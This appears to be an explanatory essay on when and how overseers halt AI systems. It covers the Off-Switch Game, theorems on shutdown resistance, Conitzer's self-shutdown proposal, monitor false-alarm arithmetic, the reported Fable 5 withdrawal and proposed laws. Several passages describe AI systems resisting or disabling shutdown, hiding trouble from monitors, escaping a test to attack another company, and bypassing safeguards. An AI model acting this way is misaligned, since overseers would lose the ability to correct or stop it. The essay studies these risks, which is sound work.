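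Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good still gains by waiting, but only 0.1.

### When the overseer makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

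6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e,

which is at least 2 only while e is at most 40%. The robot's own best guess, that the action is good, is also wrong 40% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot should wait only if the human is wrong no more often than the robot would be. A robot that is 95% sure can tolerate an error rate of only 5%.

False alarms and misses both reduce the value of waiting. If the human stops a bad action with probability d and a good one with probability f, waiting is better than acting alone when

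4d > 6f.

The left side is the harm the human prevents, and the right side is the good lost when the human stops the robot by mistake. Stopping too many harmless actions therefore weakens the robot's reason to accept oversight, much as false alarms weaken the threat of closure.

A stricter overseer can make this worse. Suppose a robot is 90% sure its action is good, and its overseer is as accurate as the bank test, which catches 90% of trouble and raises false alarms 5% of the time. Waiting for the overseer prevents 0.9 units of harm and loses 0.45 units of good. If the overseer becomes stricter, catching 96% of bad actions but also stopping 15% of good ones, waiting prevents 0.96 units of harm and loses 1.35 units of good, so the robot does better by disabling the switch.

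The tolerance for error can be much smaller. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its user. The booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, so the assistant is 90% sure that it is good, and a bad booking would do little harm. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who never errs is worth 40.5. But the assistant might mishear the user, or the user might not know what she wants. If the answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, the assistant should book without asking.

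Ignoring an unreliable overseer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Neth replies that a system's confidence in overruling its overseer is reassuring only if it is well founded. The game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. Once overseers can err, designers must instead give the system sensible initial beliefs about what people want, which may be just as hard.

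Neth also distinguishes learning the user's answer from deferring to it. Even if the user's answers are misleading 2% of the time, the hotel assistant loses nothing by hearing her answer, because it can still book the room whatever she says. A system that readily asks for advice may therefore still refuse to stop.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who errs mainly when little is at stake, allowing the action with probability

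1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 2, the human chooses wrongly 38% of the time when the action is worth 1, but only 0.7% of the time when it is worth 10. This gives the robot a strong reason to wait when the stakes are high. The assumption may be too kind to real overseers, for whom the most important decisions are often the hardest to judge.

Designers can't solve the problem by making a system unsure about everything. A system with too little confidence asks when it should act, which takes up people's time. If each question reduces the payoff by 1 unit, a robot that is 95% sure should not ask even a perfect overseer, because her answer is worth only 0.5 units. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that encouraging a robot to wait reduces the payoff more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

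Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a system will stay under the supervision of an imperfect human only if it tracks its uncertainty about what she wants. Common training methods can also make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers, and someone who cannot compare them may choose differently each time, which the system treats as a mistake.

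### When each side knows something the other does not

The human in the Off-Switch Game knows everything relevant, but real overseers often know less than the system does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that in that case a system may do better by acting alone, even if the human reasons perfectly and shares its goal.

In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

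| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code is worth −1 to her on average. A user with version 2.0 agrees, because running it is worth 2 to her on average. The average payoff is 1. The assistant does better by asking only about modern code and running legacy code without asking, which loses at most 1. The user then knows that any request concerns modern code, and she refuses if she has version 1.0. This plan has an average payoff of 7/4, higher than any other plan's.

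If the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it had, she would make the right choice every time, and always asking would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a system loses nothing by always deferring to the human if she knows everything it knows or it can tell her everything it knows.

Giving the human only some of the missing information can make the assistant ask less often. Suppose there is also a version 3.0, on which either kind of code does 1 unit of damage, and the user can tell only whether she has that version. No plan is then better than always asking. If she learns to tell all three versions apart, the assistant's best plan is again to run legacy code without asking, because she knows that any request is about modern code and can now make good use of that.

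In these examples, the user gains when the assistant bypasses her, because it has exactly her goal. But she may not be able to tell it apart from an assistant with a slightly different goal, which could also act alone whenever it calculated that its own choice would be better. An overseer might therefore accept a worse average result in return for always being asked.

### The shutdown problem

Thornley considers systems whose goals may differ from people's, since engineers may not manage to build any other kind. The shutdown problem, which Nate Soares and colleagues posed in 2015, is to design a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) add that any systems the original one has created must shut down too, and they count the problem as solved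 if the average result for the human is not negative. A system that ignored a mistaken order could meet that standard but would fail Thornley's.

Thornley proves three theorems about why the problem is hard. One shows that a system that prefers to stay on will try to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the system and being off is worth 0. People have a 50% chance of pressing the button if the system leaves it alone and a 20% chance if it interferes. Interfering then has an expected value of 8, against 5 for leaving the button alone. The theorem assumes that the system thinks at least one step ahead, ranks its options consistently, prefers better odds of a better outcome and does not mind the act of interfering. Under the same assumptions, a system that prefers to be off will try to get someone to press the button.

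A system with no preference either way would be safe but hard to make useful. Suppose a system's job is to discover facts, and it prefers finding more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run that finds three facts and a long run that finds two, it must prefer a long run that finds three to that short run. When each run can find from zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the system can be indifferent about at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button. This result assumes that, given any two outcomes, the system either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

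Interfering with the off switch usually takes time or resources, but a patient system will accept that loss. Suppose the system would give up one fact today to find three more tomorrow, and would rather carry on as normal tomorrow than be off. To be consistent, it must also prefer losing a fact today and finding the extra three tomorrow to losing nothing today and being off tomorrow. It is therefore willing to give up something today to stay on. A system with no patience would not do this, but it also could not carry out a plan. A system is useful partly because it can tell good results from slightly better ones and work towards later rewards, and these same abilities give it reasons to control its off switch.

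Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, including those in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). Thorstad (2026) cautions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that resistance during harmless tasks is weak evidence that a system would keep going when doing so would cause a catastrophe.

Thorstad also argues that Thornley's theorems leave out what a system learns from a request to stop. Suppose a system estimates a 1% chance that its plan is disastrous, and the plan is worth 10 if it is safe and −500 if it is not. Going ahead is worth 4.9 on average. A request to stop from an overseer as accurate as the bank test raises the chance of disaster to 15%. Going ahead is then worth about −68, so a system that cared about the disaster would stop.

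How much the system cares is crucial. If it gave the disaster only a tenth of its true weight, going ahead after the order would still be worth slightly more to it than stopping. Thorstad thinks a system that doesn't always do what people want is still far from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Thornley argues that there is reason to worry because engineers have little idea what goes on inside the systems they train, so they cannot be sure how much weight a system gives to people's wishes.

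The same disagreement arises over a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the behaviour it rewarded. They show that, in some new situations, most of those goals favour staying on. Thorstad objects that systems generalize from their training, so one that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake.

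Thornley suggests dropping the assumption that a system can rank any two outcomes. A system could then prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length but have no preference between short runs and long ones. Cullen and colleagues trained small systems of this kind to collect coins in simple games. The systems did nearly as well as possible for each length of game, and chose between lengths almost at random.

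Thorstad objects that this can greatly reduce performance. If a short game yields 1 coin and a long one 100, a system that chooses each half the time averages 50.5, while an ordinary system would always choose the long game and earn 100. Some of that loss is unavoidable in a system that does not try to prolong its own operation. But the system might also pass up harmless ways of running longer, such as recharging its battery.

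Benavoli and colleagues would instead give a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of useful work could outweigh it. They acknowledge that this would be hard for a system to learn from people's choices. Absolute priority also brings back the problem of tiny probabilities, because a system that applied it strictly would give up any amount of useful work to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of missing an instruction.

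### Systems that try to shut themselves down

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown a system's main goal and useful work its second. A system too weak to reach its off switch would do the useful work instead. A system strong enough to be dangerous would switch itself off, as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

Developers would put the system behind two barriers, with an off switch between them. They would make the outer barrier as strong as possible, but the inner one weak enough for any system with a dangerous ability to get through. For example, if they feared that a system might gain free access to the internet, they could create a web page that shut the system down on its first visit, and tell the system about it. A system whose goal was to be shut down would have no reason to avoid triggering the off switch.

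The proposal has several risks, many of which Conitzer lists himself. The system might delay its shutdown while it made sure of success, or choose a destructive way to achieve it. People might come to depend on a system for years before it found the switch. Thornley's result about systems that prefer to be off suggests that a system that could not reach the switch might also try to frighten its operators into pressing it.

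Conitzer shows that developers following this plan would never create a dangerous system if four things were true:

- Before a system becomes dangerous, it is already able to get through the inner barrier.
- Developers test a system at that stage before trying a stronger one.
- That system shuts itself down at once.
- Developers then immediately stop building stronger systems.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) objects that no engineer can guarantee the last of these. Conitzer shares the concern, because developers might strengthen the inner barrier and try again. A company earns nothing from a system that keeps switching itself off, so it would have a reason to break an earlier promise to stop (the problem of time inconsistency). The promise would also have to bind every developer. If ten companies were each 90% likely to stop, independently of one another, the chance that all ten would stop is only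 about 35%. This is a serious objection to relying on the proposal alone, but it applies to any alarm that developers are free to ignore.

### Which results carry over from banks and firms

The threat of closure deters a manager only if the manager would lose something in a closure. It would not deter an AI system that was indifferent to being off, though such a system would have no reason of its own to resist a halt. Designers could make the threat effective by giving the system a preference for staying on, but that would also give it a reason to disable the switch. With a system like Conitzer's, the threat would backfire, because shutting it down for misconduct would reward the misconduct.

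In the Off-Switch Game, a robot can resist being switched off even if it does not value its own survival. It resists only when it expects the human to misjudge its action, like an honest bank manager who thinks an examiner has marked good loans as bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the game to a company and its employee, but note that their robot has no interests of its own. A bank manager usually has personal interests, so an examiner who meets resistance cannot easily tell whether the manager is defending sound loans or trying to keep their job.

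The basic threshold for ending an organization compares only the harms of the two possible mistakes, so it does not depend on whether anyone wants the organization to survive. But the overseer's evidence may become less reliable if the system can predict what would trigger a halt. Even a system that placed no value on survival might hide signs of trouble to finish its task. A clean inspection would then be less reassuring, as it is when an organization's managers shred files.

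A bank run requires only depositors whose money depends on the bank's survival. Customers of an AI system may also leave early, even if the system is indifferent to being halted. Suppose a hospital schedules its nurses with an AI system that an overseer wrongly halts in 5% of months. The hospital has a 46% chance of at least one false halt in a year, so it may keep a second system ready or change suppliers. If enough customers did the same, the developer might have to withdraw a sound product. This would probably happen more slowly than a bank run, because a depositor who leaves late may lose money to those who left earlier, while a hospital can usually wait for the first false halt before deciding whether to switch.

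## Who may halt an AI system, and on what evidence

Bank supervisors and trustees act under laws that name them and set out their grounds for acting. Few such laws exist for AI systems. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez asks four questions about any power to halt a machine: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts.

It is easy to say who may stop an escalator and on what evidence. Anyone may press the stop button, and the danger is visible without expertise. People still fail to stop escalators in emergencies and sometimes stop them without good reason. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. Transit officials in Washington once avoided publicizing their escalators'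 stop buttons because they feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall.

An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks, is much harder to stop. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene: the model's output, the agent's access to tools such as email, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different companies often control these. If the developer stops the model from answering, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. The company using the agent can shut down the program, but the model keeps running for everyone else. Neither step undoes emails the agent has already sent or payments it has already made.

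Who can halt agents also depends on who runs them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), points out that an organization can stop all the agents in a system it runs alone. When several organizations' agents share a marketplace, each organization controls only its own, and on the open internet nobody governs the whole. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI took another four days to find that they were its own.

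### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and had two AI models from rival companies code the other 1,400 independently. Perez then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (80%), nobody and nothing stopped the system.

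Private organizations decided on 76 of the 241 stops, including Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it produced racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Automatic cutoffs inside the system accounted for the remaining 32.

Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases someone had a way to stop the system but did not use it. In 506 the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make others use it, and in 126 the technology itself was missing. Where the harm was physical or the system acted largely on its own, the missing element was usually technical. A law that gives an official the power to stop a robot achieves little if the robot cannot reliably detect danger and stop in time.

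The cases were hard to code. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but they agreed in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. Deciding what counts as a stop is also hard. A shopping mall took its security robots off patrol within days of one running into a child, and Perez coded this as no stop because the harm was already over. But Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian counts as a stop. The finding about legal authority depends heavily on treating deepfakes and similar material as a legal problem, although nobody can reliably screen such material in advance.

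A catalogue of harms also leaves out many systems that someone stopped in time, and it isn't designed to record harmless systems that someone halted by mistake. So the 80% figure is good evidence that harmful systems often keep running, but it doesn't show that overseers should halt systems more readily.

### One task, one user or a whole model

Suppose a company's automatic monitor checks 1 million tasks a day, of which 10 are dangerous. It catches 99% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly halts 0.1% of the others. Each day it halts about 10 dangerous tasks and 1,000 harmless ones, so a halted task has only about a 1% chance of being dangerous. The chance is this low because dangerous tasks are so rare, even though the monitor is far more accurate than the bank test in the earlier examples.

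That is good enough for halting a single task. If a harmless task is worth $5 to its user and a dangerous one does $10,000 of damage, halting is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 5/10,005, or about 0.05%. The mistaken halts cost about $5,000 a day, and the correct ones prevent about $99,000 of damage.

Suspending a user requires more evidence. Suppose 50,000 users each run 20 tasks a day, and one of them is responsible for all 10 dangerous tasks. The monitor already halts nearly all of those, so suspending that user prevents only the damage from the tasks it misses, about $1,000 a day on average. Suspending an innocent user loses $100 a day. Suspension is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the user is the dangerous one exceeds 100/1,100, or about 9%.

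| Alarms from one user in a day | Innocent users with that many | Chance that such a user is the dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | about 990 | 0.1% |
| At least two | about 9 | just under 10% |
| At least three | fewer than 1 a fortnight | about 95% |

The company should therefore suspend a user after two alarms in a day, but not after one. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but a security researcher who spends all day finding software flaws in order to fix them might set off dozens. A company that only counted alarms would suspend some of the people who make software safer.

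Halting the whole model would lose $5 million a day. The monitor lets only about $1,000 of damage through, so a halt would be a mistake even though everyone knows that some tasks are dangerous. If someone found a way past the monitor and all 10 dangerous tasks got through, the damage would be $100,000 a day, a fiftieth of the loss from halting. A halt makes sense only if the possible damage is much larger. Suppose officials fear that attackers could use the model to do $400 million of damage, and the problem would take 19 days to investigate and fix. Halting the model for that long would cost $95 million, so officials should be at least 95/495, or 19%, sure that the threat is real before halting it.

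Alarms about individual tasks are poor evidence for halting a model, because a monitor like this one raises about 1,000 false alarms on a normal day. An overseer needs evidence of a fault that affects the model everywhere, such as a way around its safeguards that anyone could use.

Real classifiers, the smaller AI systems that check users' requests and a model's answers, can be far less selective than the monitor in the example. Anthropic's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions with its model Fable 5, according to company figures reported by Tech Jacks Solutions. At 5%, a million sessions would produce 50,000 interventions. The figure includes correct interventions, so the false-alarm rate must be lower, but if nearly all sessions are harmless, most of the interventions were probably unnecessary.

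Many of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A weaker model answers the blocked requests, so a mistaken block does the user little harm, and a low threshold is reasonable.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

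Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave a small group of cybersecurity organizations the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and officials had not objected.

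On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had something to lose by reporting the problem. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, but their calls added little evidence if they were passing on what Amazon had found. Reports also mentioned fears of unauthorized Chinese access, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

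Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Accounts of the deadline differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that someone called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes, and did not explain the threat. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic rejected a request to take the models down voluntarily within 24 hours.

At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order allowed Americans to keep their access, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

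In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the danger, and that the bypass the company had seen amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending computer systems need AI to answer.

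The government never published its evidence. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official added that models below Mythos's level did not pose the same threat. That is reasonable, because a hole in the safeguards of a very capable model matters more than the same hole in a weaker one. But how much it mattered here depends on whether the hole gave access to the model's dangerous abilities or only to ordinary ones.

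Anthropic's argument was partly about how much a halt would achieve. If attackers could get 90% of the same help from other models, halting Fable would prevent only $40 million of the $400 million in damage in the earlier example, and the threshold would rise from 19% to 70%. Anthropic later reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight it tested could reproduce the one attack Fable demonstrated. This is strong evidence that the reported behaviour was not unusually dangerous, though it comes from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion. It is weaker evidence about what someone might have achieved by developing the technique further.

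Each side had reasons to misjudge the threshold for a halt. Anthropic would lose money and customers by withdrawing Fable, while most of the damage from an attack would fall on others. Officials would be blamed for an attack but would not bear the losses from a mistaken halt. CEPA, a think tank, points out that the administration was already in a lawsuit with Anthropic over another matter. The lawsuit is a good reason to require officials to present their evidence to someone who can check it, though it does not show that the order was retaliation.

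Someone can oppose the order and still think Anthropic was wrong to refuse the earlier request. Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no real bypass, but that the company should have taken Fable down when officials asked. In the example, a one-day pause to examine Amazon's report would have cost $5 million, compared with $95 million for 19 days. But a company can't be sure that officials will let it end a pause it began voluntarily.

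On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Government researchers tested the classifier before the government lifted the controls. The dispute therefore ended with stricter blocking of individual requests instead of a halt on the whole model.

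The order's legal basis was also in doubt. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the use of export law plausible but the facts unclear. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, letting a foreigner use a model on an American server may not count as exporting it, because the software never leaves the country. War on the Rocks reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order on 23 June.

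The order probably made later threats more believable, whether or not it was justified. That same month, OpenAI delayed its next model under protest at the government's request. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the government had in effect begun licensing AI models.

### Who holds the power in late 2026

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system while it is running. The other four cover actions such as suspending a service or revoking a licence to use it. None of the forty specifies who may authorize a restart or what evidence they need.

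The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for the general-purpose models that many products rely on. The company that supplies a high-risk system must build in a stop button or similar control that halts it "in a safe state", a term the Act does not define. Organizations that use such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it may be dangerous even when used as instructed. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

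The duty to suspend has the same weakness as the mortgage trustees' duty to act. It begins only when the user has reason to suspect a problem, but the Act gives the user no independent way to find one. The supplier writes the instructions and knows most about the system. A hospital may notice that its system gives some patients strange advice but be unable to tell whether the fault is in the model or in the hospital's own records.

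Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities can order a supplier to recall a dangerous system, but no public authority may press the stop button itself. The Act defines recall to include disabling the system's use. The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power covers only the European market, so a model withdrawn there could keep running elsewhere.

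No US federal law gives an agency a general power to halt an AI model. An executive order of June 2026 directs officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government early access to their models for up to 30 days, but it does not authorize compulsory licensing. California requires developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. Neither state gives the office that receives the reports the power to halt a model.

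The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create such a power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July, and Congress has not passed it. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. They would have to be able to cut off a particular user, stop the model from producing output, or shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order steps in proportion to the danger after finding that one of these had happened outside structured testing:

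- The system sabotaged an instruction to shut down.
- It unintentionally caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage.
- It hid an ability or action from a monitor.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court.

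This bill might not have covered either of the events that made the subject urgent. Bypassing a model's safeguards does not clearly meet any of the four conditions, unless officials treat a model that ignores its developer's restrictions as pursuing an unintended goal. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test but after leaving the test environment, so lawyers could dispute whether the attack happened "outside" testing. The bill's emergency power also applies only after an incident has occurred. That protects developers from orders based on suspicion alone, but an order could come too late if the first incident is a catastrophe.

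Developers' safety policies mostly concern models they have not yet released. Perez finds that Anthropic's policy commits it to delay development or release in some circumstances, and that Google DeepMind's provides for withholding a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If a model reaches OpenAI's highest danger level, the company promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. None of the three policies commits its developer to halting a model already in use.

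"Halting development" can also mean stopping only some of the work. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the highest level for hacking ability. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it. Continuing may have been sensible, since researchers need to test a model to learn how dangerous it is. But an outside overseer should ask exactly which activities a company will stop.

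### Where the comparison with banks and trusts holds

A halted model can restart with all its abilities intact. For most purposes, halting it is therefore more like pausing an organization than ending one, so an overseer can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a permanent closure would require. Later review is also more useful than it is for a closed bank, because a court that finds a halt mistaken can order the government to let the model run again.

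Restarting a halted model doesn't undo all the losses from the halt. Fable's absence was "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers who had come to rely on it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Suppose a halt forces a small company to rebuild its product on a rival model. V, the value lost through a mistaken halt, includes the cost of rebuilding but not the fees the rival now collects, because the halted model's developer loses what the rival gains.

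An overseer that halts one developer's AI model needs to know what other developers' models can do. Users may move to a model with weaker safeguards, and the halt could then increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Rivals matter less in bank supervision, because when a supervisor closes a reckless bank, its borrowers may go to a more careful one.

A bank has one charter, which its supervisor can revoke, but anyone who has a model's files can run another copy. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The agency relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them, because an outsider cannot easily confirm that no copies remain. Permanently ending a model may therefore be harder than closing a bank, even though halting one copy is much easier.

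Overseers of AI could learn most from the preparations that make bank closures less harmful, such as having a buyer ready. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going when an AI system stops, such as sorting emergency patients or maintaining the water supply. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider requiring companies to be able to move essential operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Such preparations lower the threshold for halting an AI system, as they do for closing a bank, and reduce the pressure to end a justified halt too soon.

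Unlike a bank, an AI company can usually warn its customers of a halt without causing a run. A hospital that depends on the model may need a few hours' notice to switch to its backup safely. But if the concern is that attackers might use the model, a warning would be dangerous because they would hurry to use it before it stopped.

Unlike a bank closure, a halt needs rules for restarting the system. Perez recommends that every emergency order state its reasons and the conditions for lifting the halt, and that it expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. Without an expiry date, officials could leave a model off indefinitely by not deciding, and its customers would eventually have to treat the halt as permanent.
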